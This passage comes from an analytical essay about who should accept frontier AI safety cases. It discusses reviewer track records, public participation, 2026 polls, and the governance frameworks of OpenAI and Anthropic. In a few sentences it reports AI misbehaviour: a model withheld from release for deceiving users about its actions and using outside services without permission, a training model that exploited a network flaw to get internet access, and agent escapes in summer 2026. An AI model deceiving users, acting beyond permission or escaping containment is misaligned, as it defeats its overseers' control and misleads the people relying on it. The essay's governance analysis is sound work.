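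This reply is strong, because a field that publishes its mistakes deserves more trust than one that hides them, and the epistemic view calls for, among other things, an outside group able to investigate a developer. But test pilots fly where a crash is unlikely to hit anyone on the ground, while these tests reached a company that was not taking part. The correction also came after the breach. Correcting errors afterwards is how aviation became safe, and it is good enough when people can recover from the errors, but it would not help with a first mistake that killed millions. Outsiders also cannot tell from a handful of disclosures how many incidents developers missed or concealed.

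### A record that would earn deference

A reviewer could earn deference by keeping a record that others can check, but it would have to show separately how many false claims she accepted and how many sound ones she rejected, not just how many of her verdicts were correct. Suppose a reviewer examines 200 claims about safeguards, of which 10 are false. If she accepts them all, she is right 95% of the time. A more careful colleague catches 8 of the 10 false claims and wrongly rejects 12 sound ones. He is right only 93% of the time, but he lets through two dangerous errors instead of ten.

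For each case, it would need at least the following:

- the reviewer's probability that each important claim would hold, written down before anyone knew the answer
- what later happened, as established by someone who works for neither the reviewer nor the developer
- the prediction a simple rule would have made, such as that a new filter will last as long as the previous one
- the hazards that were still open when the reviewer recommended acceptance, and her reasons for accepting anyway
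- the evidence she asked for and did not get

The third item is there because even skilled forecasters in the 2022 tournament did not beat simple rules. The fourth would have exposed the state of the Nimrod safety case before the aircraft flew to Afghanistan.

Overconfidence would show up fairly quickly. If a reviewer gives each of 100 independent claims a 99% chance of holding and is as accurate as she thinks, about one should fail, and the chance that five or more fail is about 0.3%. Five failures would therefore be a strong reason to stop trusting her at that level of confidence. The record should also include claims that outsiders chose, or she could improve her score by predicting only what is easy.

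Even a good record on filters would not be a reason to defer to a reviewer on the yearly probability of a catastrophe, because accuracy on the tournament's questions with early answers was little help in deciding whose long-term estimates to believe. When a safety case depends on that probability, she should report a range, explain which assumptions produce each end of it, and say how the conclusion would change if she had overlooked something. If only the lower end meets the risk threshold, her record on filters is no reason for the decision-maker to choose it.

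## What public participation does to decisions and their acceptance

Specialists disagree too much about the probability of an AI catastrophe for a decision-maker to simply defer to them. She might also consult the public, because a larger group may notice what the specialists missed, or because people may accept a decision more readily if they had a say in it. These two effects need separate evidence, since a public hearing can calm people without exposing any errors, and a citizens' panel can improve a decision that most people still resent. Christiano and Lazar would give people a say even if it had neither effect.

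### What a majority can get right

Condorcet's jury theorem, which Estlund doubts applies to politics, is the usual mathematical argument for asking many people. Suppose that 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question, that each is right with probability $p$, and that they err independently. The majority is right if at least 51 people are, which has probability

$$\sum_{k=51}^{101} \binom{101}{k} p^k (1-p)^{101-k}.$$

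| Chance that each voter is right | Chance that a majority of 101 is right | Chance that a majority of 1,001 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 84% | 99.9% |

Condorcet's jury theorem implies that the majority of a large group of independent voters is almost certain to be right if each voter's chance of being right is above 50%, and almost certain to be wrong if it is below 50%. On technical claims, it can easily be below. Most people probably see a long run of clean tests as proof of safety, even when it is weak evidence. The theorem also applies only to questions with a right answer, and how much risk to tolerate may not be one.

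Independence is even harder to achieve, because nearly everyone would learn about a safety case from the same few documents. Suppose all the voters read the same summary, which has an 80% chance of being accurate. Each voter has a 65% chance of being right if it is accurate and a 15% chance if it is not, so on average each is still right 55% of the time. But with 101 voters, the majority is right almost exactly when the summary is accurate, about 80% of the time, and a million voters would do no better. A second summary by someone independent of the developer would help more than any number of extra voters.

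Requiring more votes for acceptance reduces the risk of accepting an unsafe system, but it can also block safe ones unless voters are accurate enough. Suppose 101 independent voters are each right 55% of the time about whether a system is safe. They would accept 16% of unsafe systems by simple majority. If acceptance required two thirds of the votes, they would accept almost no unsafe systems, but also fewer than one in a hundred safe ones. If good evidence and discussion raised each voter's accuracy to 75%, the two-thirds rule would accept about 97% of safe systems and still reject practically all unsafe ones.

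But discussion makes voters less independent, since a confident speaker can mislead the whole group. We can't tell from the theorem whether people gain more from talking than they lose.

### What hundreds of environmental decisions suggest

The best evidence comes from environmental policy, where American law has long required agencies to consult the public. In *Democracy in Practice* (2002), Thomas Beierle and Jerry Cayford examined 239 published case studies of public participation in American environmental decisions. They scored every case on the same features and results, such as whether participants contributed new information or ideas and whether the decision was better than what would otherwise have happened. Most of the cases they could judge on these points showed some improvement. Intensive processes, in which a small group met repeatedly and tried to reach agreement, tended to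 do better than ordinary public hearings. How the responsible agency ran the process mattered more than how bitter the dispute had been beforehand.

In 2008 a panel of the US National Research Council reviewed this and other research in *Public Participation in Environmental Assessment and Decision Making*. It concluded that participation, when done well, improves both the quality and legitimacy of decisions, and that agencies generally don't have to sacrifice one for the other. Badly run participation can do more harm than good. The panel wanted agencies to be open about their assumptions and uncertainties and to let independent experts check the official analysis, which would also address the problem of the single misleading summary.

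*Does stakeholder participation improve environmental governance?* (Newig, Jager and colleagues, 2023) is a meta-analysis of 305 cases from Western democracies. Trained readers scored how many kinds of people took part, how intensively they communicated, how much power they had over the result, and how well the resulting plan or agreement protected the environment. Processes that gave participants real power tended to produce more protective decisions, which is evidence against relying on consultation alone. But a more protective decision isn't always a better one, since a reviewer could be protective by rejecting every safety case, including sound ones.

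All three works depend on what researchers chose to write up. Suppose half of 1,000 participatory processes improve the decision, and researchers publish 30% of the successes but only 10% of the failures. Readers would then find 150 successes and 50 failures, and conclude that participation improves decisions three times in four. Comparing published cases with one another avoids only some of this bias. Nobody assigned agencies at random to share power, so those that do may already be more competent or more committed to protecting the environment.

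People who fish in a river may know things about it that the agency doesn't, and they can see later whether the plan worked. Few members of the public can inspect a frontier AI model, and nobody can check a yearly probability of one in ten million by waiting to see what happens. Participation is therefore more likely to improve the list of dangers than the estimate of their probability. For example, a nurse might tell reviewers that everyone on her ward shares one login, which defeats a safeguard that limits how much each user can ask. The reviewers could then test for the problem. A combined risk estimate leaves out any failure that nobody listed, so her information could improve the assessment even if she has no view on the final number.

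### Having a voice and getting one's way

Psychologists have used controlled experiments to test whether people accept decisions they had a say in. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Lind, Kanfer and Earley gave university students a scheduling task with a work goal. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some only afterwards, when it could no longer make a difference, and the rest not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it fairer than those who never spoke did.

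This suggests that people value being heard partly for its own sake, perhaps because it shows respect. It also means that a staged hearing could make a company look fairer. The experiment used a small laboratory task, and people might react very differently to a staged hearing about a risk to their lives. Even so, a rise in perceived fairness is poor evidence that the decision-maker listened.

Accepting a decision is different from rating the procedure as fair. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2019) reports many experiments on acceptance, some with invented decisions and some in real settings. Fair procedures had the kind of effect earlier research had found, but whether people got the decision they wanted affected their acceptance much more. Esaiasson and colleagues concluded that democratic governments can win little acceptance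 through procedure alone.

If people judge a decision mainly by whether they agree with it, those who think a model should not have been released will mostly stay opposed, whether a chief executive, a minister or a citizens' panel approved the release. Public approval of a panel's decision to block a release would not show that the panel had won people over, because they might have approved just as much if a minister had blocked it. A more useful test would compare opponents of a release who learn that a panel approved it with similar opponents who learn that the company approved it alone.

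### Early trials with AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI model should follow. Participants proposed rules and voted on one another's, contributing 1,127 statements and about 38,000 votes. The organisers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, turned the rules with broad support into a "constitution", and trained a model on it. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues report in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) that about half of the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The model trained on the public version did about as well as one trained on Anthropic's on tests of language and mathematics, and showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories.

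Public input did not make this model worse and may have made it better in one respect. But the published tests compared the two models and did not measure how willing people were to accept them. Participants also had no say in whether Anthropic released a model or how much risk it could impose. *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri 2024) objects to company-written constitutions because they rely on the public trusting a company with political choices. Abiri would have citizens draft a constitution through hearings, assemblies and online consultations, and then require developers to train every frontier model in the country on it. He calls this a thought experiment, partly because it assumes that the training method works as its developers claim. A safety case would need evidence for that assumption.

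Other organisers have used citizens' panels for broader questions. In 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how AI chatbots should behave. In early 2024, during Belgium's presidency of the Council of the European Union, 60 randomly chosen residents of Belgium met over several weekends and wrote recommendations on AI policy. Unlike opinion polls, both gave people time to learn and talk. Neither group had to choose a risk threshold or decide whether a safety case met one.

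*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) reports the results of a consultation held between August and October 2024 and a survey of 166 experts. The paper notes that nobody has settled which thresholds would be appropriate or how to set them. Developers' own policies show little sign of public involvement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores these policies partly on whether the developer consulted the public or sought regulators' guidance about how much risk to tolerate, and at least one developer scored zero.

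### What the 2026 polls asked

Polls reach far more people than panels do. In September 2026, 74% of American adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 55% thought slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing, while the rest were unsure or didn't answer. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that few people wanted to stop AI development altogether, because most thought the United States needs AI to compete and could gain medical breakthroughs from it.

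In Semafor, Gold (2026), *The public wants a say in AI development*, reports a poll in which voters in both parties wanted the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide the future of AI. The poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had opposed, and few voters of any party would choose billionaires over the public. The same voters ranked AI last among 13 issues, so many of them may not have thought much about it.

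| Poll | Who answered, and when | What it asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults; published 30 September 2026 | Whether AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times | 1,277 US adults online; four days ending 20 September 2026 | Whether safe and responsible development matters more than staying ahead of other countries | 73% safe development, 23% staying ahead |
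| CBS News/YouGov, in CBS News | 2,051 US adults; 16–18 September 2026 | What should happen to AI development | Slow it down; very few would stop it |
| Semafor, in Gold | 1,502 registered voters; September 2026 | Who should decide the future of AI | The public, not billionaires |

These answers suggest that a company would struggle to convince people it has the standing to accept its own safety case. They are less helpful to a regulator choosing a risk threshold. The 86% in Quinnipiac's poll who support independent standards could include both someone who would accept a 1% chance of catastrophe for a cure for cancer and someone who would refuse one in ten million. People who support a standard without knowing how much risk it allows have not consented to that risk.

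Words such as "moderate" hide disagreement about how much risk is acceptable. In a Politico poll of 2,064 American adults, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* combines these three groups. But people may disagree about whether a 1% risk of extinction is moderate or intolerable. Of all respondents, 48% favoured a pause in AI development and 31% wanted development to continue.

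Answers about who should be in charge also depend on how the question is worded. In April 2026, 43% of voters said that AI companies should be responsible for AI safety, 28% chose the government and 26% an independent third party, according to Verasight's *91% of U.S. Voters Want AI Regulated* (2026). "Responsible" can mean having a duty to make a product safe or having the right to decide whether it is safe enough, so someone who wants developers to prove safety and a regulator to judge the proof could name either as responsible. This ambiguity may explain why the result seems hard to reconcile with the distrust of AI companies in other polls.

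In June the same firm asked 1,690 adults about particular powers, and 81% said they would let the federal government block the release of any AI system deemed risky. Only 30% trusted the government more than leading developers to judge whether a model is safe (Verasight 2026). Some people seem willing to give the government a veto without thinking it the better judge, which is close to Estlund's distinction between being an expert and being the boss. The question did not specify who would decide whether a system was risky, or how risky it would have to be.

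People's views also depend on the benefits they expect from AI. Social Europe (2026) describes a survey of 24,493 people in 11 countries, conducted before the 2026 debate about frontier AI. Majorities in every country wanted an independent authority to regulate generative AI, from about 60% in Italy and South Korea to over 80% in the United Kingdom. But support for strict regulation of AI that replaces workers was highest when the job losses brought firms no extra profit, and lowest when the technology also created new jobs. A poll that asks about AI's dangers without describing its benefits may therefore miss much of what people would weigh in deciding whether to release a model.

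### How much risk people would tolerate

To choose a risk threshold, a regulator would need to know what probability of catastrophe people would accept, and for what benefit. Surveys more often measure how likely people think a catastrophe is. In the questionnaire for *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), for instance, people use one slider to rate the likelihood that AI causes human extinction in the next decade or two, and another to rate how much extinction would matter. Someone could answer 5% and "catastrophic" whether or not she would accept a 1% risk.

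*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that half of the 933 respondents to an Australian survey would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer, and 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%. The survey's technical report dates from November 2025 (University of Queensland, *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap*, 2026), so respondents answered before the AI agent escapes of summer 2026.

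This is much closer to what a regulator needs, but it leaves a wide range of possible limits. Half the respondents would set a limit below 1% even for enormous benefits, which could be one in a thousand or zero. Supporting a delay also doesn't show that people would accept the remaining 0.5%, since someone might want to wait ten years for the lower risk and then refuse that too.

Noetel, who helped run the survey and argues for stronger regulation, also reports that 94% of respondents expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. This sounds like a threshold, but it could mean several different ones. Flying kills about 150 people a year by his figures. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, or 800 million people, would have the same expected yearly toll at a probability of

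$$\frac{150}{800{,}000{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{5{,}300{,}000}.$$

A regulator could instead use the American aviation limit for catastrophic failures, which is one in a billion per flight-hour. For a system that runs all 8,760 hours of the year, that is about one in 114,000 a year, nearly fifty times as high. Respondents who wanted AI to be as safe as flying had not chosen between the two limits.

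A better survey would give every group the same description of the benefits but different probabilities, from one in a hundred to one in ten million. It would show some people percentages and others odds, because the format can change answers enormously. It would also let people answer that no risk is acceptable, and it would need to say what the risk is measured against. Ziosi and colleagues report that many developers now consider only the risk a model adds to some baseline, and that they use different baselines.

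Suppose such a survey found that 50% of people would accept a risk of one in a hundred and 90% would accept one in ten million. A regulator who chose the lower limit would still expose 10% of people to a risk they had refused. If Esaiasson and colleagues are right, explaining how fairly the regulator chose the limit would do little to change those people's minds.

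## Who accepts safety cases in 2026 and on whose authority

Frontier AI companies mostly decide for themselves how much risk to impose on the public and whether a model stays within that limit. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that the leading laboratories "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks". He wants democratically accountable standards and independent checks to replace this private system.

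Developers of the most capable models can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by signing its code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework for managing severe risks. California requires large developers to publish such a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they break it, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Neither law makes a company wait for an official to accept a safety case before it releases a model. Companies also write the commitments that California enforces, so a company can reduce its risk of a fine by promising less.

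### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI has described its procedures for different decisions in several documents. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 28 September 2026, covers reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards success. OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI capability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

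The journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how a team would get permission to train:

1. The team writes a safety case covering how it trains the model to behave, how it contains the model and how it monitors it.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate assessment of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
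4. Internal overseers can see the safety case, and auditors get enough access to check its claims.
5. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company starts a plan to pause every affected run.

OpenAI was still implementing these guidelines when it published them. On the epistemic view, the dissent report is the best part of the design. The team behind the Nimrod safety case assumed that the aircraft was safe, and nobody had the job of arguing that it wasn't.

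The vetoes help only to the extent that the leaders make different mistakes. Suppose each of three leaders would miss a dangerous flaw 30% of the time. If they err independently, all three miss it in $0.3^3$, or 2.7%, of cases. If they all rely on the same misleading test report, the figure stays close to 30%. A good dissent report gives them a second source, but its writer and the leaders who read it all work for OpenAI.

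These vetoes also don't apply to the decision to deploy a model, which exposes the most people. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which governs its releases, sets two capability levels. "High" models could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and need sufficient safeguards before release. "Critical" models could open up new routes to severe harm, and also need safeguards during development. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, assesses the model and the remaining risk and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership then decides, and the framework allows it to do so without the group's participation. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's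 board can demand reports and reverse the decision.

OpenAI began rewriting this framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, adds that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before outsiders can use it. The company's conclusions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee. This wording allows the two bodies to examine cases but does not guarantee that they will examine every one.

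The board committee is the most independent part of this arrangement because it belongs to the foundation, not the business. Zico Kolter chairs it, and the OpenAI Foundation has announced that Paul Christiano (not the philosopher Thomas Christiano), an AI safety researcher who evaluated frontier models for the American government, will join it. Both are well qualified to find faults in a safety case. But no electorate or legislature chose them, so someone exposed to the remaining risk could still ask, as Estlund does, what makes an expert the boss.

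### What OpenAI counts as acceptable

OpenAI explains how it accepts remaining risk in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. The framework covers, among other things, any foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of losses, in a single incident. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons such as engineered viruses, and loss of control over a model, but the framework sets no maximum acceptable probability for any of them.

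OpenAI places models in capability tiers, adds a safety margin and makes a "holistic judgment" from all the evidence. It writes down why it considers the risk acceptable and what could make that justification fail, which is close to a safety case with a stated scope. The company also says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. Douglas would approve of that rule because the company decides in advance which kind of error it would rather make.

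A reviewer can use the tiers to check whether a model could help a novice create a known biological threat, but not whether the remaining risk is one in a thousand or one in ten million.

The public can see some of the reasoning. OpenAI publishes details of its assessments when it launches a model, and it promises to publish the findings of its investigations into serious incidents. It also publishes material changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, with reasons, within 30 days of making them. These disclosures make its decisions more public, but the 30-day window means OpenAI could loosen a rule and release a model under it before anyone outside the company knew the rule had changed.

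OpenAI's framework gives people outside the company no right to reopen a decision. OpenAI "may solicit" the views of outside experts and other stakeholders, so it chooses whether to ask and whom. The board of its Irish subsidiary oversees severe risks for EU purposes, which means European regulators can hold a company responsible, but Europeans have no representative. OpenAI partly meets Daniels and Sabin's publicity condition for a fair process but does not meet their appeals condition.

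### Two times OpenAI stopped

A defender of the outcome view would care more about what the committees have done than about who sits on them. OpenAI can point to two recent decisions that slowed it down. In one, in September 2026, it dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model was dishonest with users about its actions more often than its predecessor was, and that it would push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside services when this might be unsafe.

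This shows that OpenAI can reject a model shortly before launch. It is weaker evidence that the company would reject a dangerous model that its customers wanted, because commercial and safety reasons both favored rejecting this one. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users.

The other decision came after a model in training got limited access to the internet on 20 September. The model used a flaw in OpenAI's network settings, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and says it can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command.

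OpenAI needed no special authority to stop, because stopping endangered nobody outside the company. But restarting meant accepting whatever risk remained under the new safeguards. OpenAI made that decision too, and no law required it to convince anyone else first.

### Anthropic's reports and outside evaluators

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy made the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" responsible for decisions about training and release. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the policy also required them to share each release decision and the evidence for it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, before the release. It let staff report breaches anonymously, and it called for an outside reviewer to check about once a year whether Anthropic had followed its procedures, but not whether the procedures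 had kept the risk low.

Under the same policy, Anthropic weakened a security standard one week before it released Claude Opus 4, which had to meet that standard, and did not justify the change. This fails Lazar's test of how a company uses its power. The new standard may have been adequate, but changing a rule just as it starts to apply gives outsiders good reason to suspect that the company prioritized the launch over security.

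Anthropic replaced this policy in February 2026 with version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which relies on Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmaps. Semafor reported that the company had also dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Risk Reports, like OpenAI's written justifications, can give outsiders reasons to examine, but in both companies the people who want to release the model still judge whether those reasons are good enough.

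The competitor clause is harder to defend to someone at risk. For it to count as a relevant reason in Daniels and Sabin's sense, the company would need evidence for each release that holding back would make things worse. A policy that refers only to the size of the company's lead doesn't provide that evidence.

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who work inside a company can see tests that went badly and ask for ones that nobody ran. This access would meet one of the main requirements for competent review.

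Whether outside evaluation would also help the public depends on what the evaluators may publish. None of the twelve company policies examined in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* contained a promise to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. If an evaluator finds a serious flaw but may tell only the chief executive, the chief executive is better informed but nobody else is. Even evaluators who can publish are only reviewers, because the company keeps the power to accept the risk.

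### Scores for twelve companies

The same evaluation shows how common these gaps are. The research organisation SaferAI, which first published it in December 2025, scored the safety policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored highest with 34% overall, OpenAI came second with 33%, and the median was 18%.

The companies did much worse at setting a risk tolerance, which means stating how much risk they would accept. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16%, xAI 13% and Magic 9%. Anthropic, G42, Microsoft and Amazon each scored 7%, Google DeepMind 4%, and NVIDIA, Naver and Cohere 3% each. Meta did best because it described the catastrophes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. No company defined its tolerance by combining a severity of harm with a probability.

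The policies define disaster differently. xAI set its threshold for deliberate misuse at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 150 people would meet xAI's threshold but fall well below the Preparedness Framework's, though it would count under the later framework OpenAI wrote for regulators.

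SaferAI also looked for evidence that companies had consulted the public or sought guidance from regulators about their risk tolerance. Eleven of the twelve scored zero, including Amazon, for which the reviewers reported finding no evidence of either. Google DeepMind scored 10%, but only because it mentioned using published research and information shared through industry forums, neither of which involves consulting the public.

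By contrast, ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. So most could say who decides and what steps they follow, but not how much risk that person may accept or who agreed to that level of risk.

These scores measure what companies wrote, not what they did. A company might have consulted people without mentioning it, or promised careful reviews and skipped them. The scores also involve judgment, and SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's policy. Anthropic's scores are for the policy it replaced in February 2026.

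Someone who holds the procedural view should be especially wary of the overall ranking, because consultation hardly affects it. It makes up half of a criterion worth 20% of the score for setting a risk tolerance, which is worth 35% of one of four equal parts:

$$0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.35 \times 0.25 \approx 0.9\%.$$

A company could ignore the public completely and still score 99% on SaferAI's test of risk management. That is reasonable for a test of risk management, so a high score is little evidence that the company has a right to decide.

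### Letting society decide

OpenAI's leaders now say that the company should not choose the most important limits itself. Around the beginning of December 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that society set shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. A company would have to prove that its safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a limit (InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026)). OpenAI has also said that the decision whether to build AI systems that improve themselves without human involvement should depend partly on "informed democratic choices", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*.

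This is close to the division of labour that Koessler and colleagues recommend. But OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would have, and "society" has no way to refuse until those questions are settled.

The choice of units matters too. OpenAI wants to base the limits largely on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, then over $N$ words

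$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right).$$

A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower figure. Perplexity may track general ability, but it does not measure how many people a model could harm. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between companies and do not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom adds that OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. If voters set a perplexity limit, they would have to trust the company to tell them when a model had reached it.

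### Other possible deciders

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a body that the industry would fund and the government would supervise. FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers, is similar. It gets most of its funding from fees on the firms it regulates, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. A body of this kind can pay well enough to hire people who understand frontier models, and its authority would come from an elected government, but it would still depend on the companies for money.

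Appeals tend to serve the regulated party. A broker punished by FINRA can appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission and then to a court. If an AI body copied this, a company could challenge the rejection of its safety case, but a person exposed to the risk would need a separate right to challenge an acceptance.

thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint body by early 2027, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). It could spread good practice faster than a legislature and keep a company from losing business for being more careful than its rivals. But its authority would come from an agreement among three companies that lack the standing to impose a risk on strangers, and agreeing with one another doesn't give them that standing. Lehane himself writes that industry standards should complement, not replace, mandatory rules and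 democratic oversight.

By 9 September 2026, California's legislature had passed two bills on outside review, which were then on their way to the governor. SB 813 would set up a process for recognising independent organisations competent to assess AI risks. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence and openness. OpenAI supports both bills but would prefer national rules.

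State recognition would give an auditor's verdict some public authority, and it could help ministers or citizens who cannot judge expertise themselves. It would also answer part of Viehoff's worry about titles, as long as the state withdrew recognition from careless auditors. But an auditor who assesses a risk does not accept it on anyone's behalf. Unless another law lets the state block a release after a bad report, the company would still decide whether to release.

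The legal scholar Kevin Frazier proposes a citizens' council, selected by lot, to choose the constitutions that guide how models behave. The council would not judge safety cases. A constitution might forbid a model to help with weapons, for example, while a safety case has to show that the model will actually refuse. The public would therefore have a direct say over values without having to assess test results. The council would not decide how often a model may fail before the risk is too high, although that is also a question of values. A similar council could set that threshold, but this would go beyond Frazier's proposal.

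| Decider or reviewer | Source of authority | Expert independence | Public say | Route of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's leadership, at present | Control of the company | Low among staff, higher on the foundation's board committee | None required | Internal only |
| Anthropic's leadership, at present | Control of the company | Low among staff, higher if embedded evaluators can publish | None required | Internal only |
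| Hassabis's proposed body | Government supervision | Depends on how far its funders can influence it | Indirect, through elected government | Could run to the supervising agency and the courts |
| SAFA, planned for early 2027 | Agreement among three developers | Weak if its founders control appointments | None unless the founders add it | None for outsiders unless the founders add it |
| Auditors recognised by California | State law, if enacted | Better than company staff if the state enforces the rules | Indirect, through state elections | Depends on the state's rules |
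| Frazier's citizens' council | Selection by lot, under whatever law creates it | Members are not experts and would need independent advisers | Direct for the few selected | Would not decide on safety cases |

Nobody in the table combines expert independence, a public mandate and an appeal open to outsiders. Dean Ball objects that giving all three to a single licensing agency would concentrate too much power. A government could use the agency to punish a company it disliked, and a large company could use it to keep out small ones. SAFA could also be used to keep out small companies, if three leading developers come to write the standards that their competitors have to meet.

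This is a good reason to limit a licensing agency's powers and let courts review its decisions, but a weaker reason to prefer the present arrangement, in which each company in effect licenses itself. That arrangement is weaker on this point because power over any one model is as concentrated as it could be, and the people who hold that power profit from approving the model.

Ball's proposed network of private inspectors resembles the system that SB 813 would create. It avoids a single point of control, but it gives developers a chance to shop around. Suppose that a competent auditor wrongly passes an unsafe model 10% of the time. If a developer can hire five such auditors, whose errors are independent, and publish only the most favourable report, the chance that at least one passes the model is

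$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%.$$

Every auditor in this example is honest and independent, but the developer still gets the answer it wants by choosing among them. To prevent this, the state would have to assign the auditor or make the developer publish every report it commissioned.
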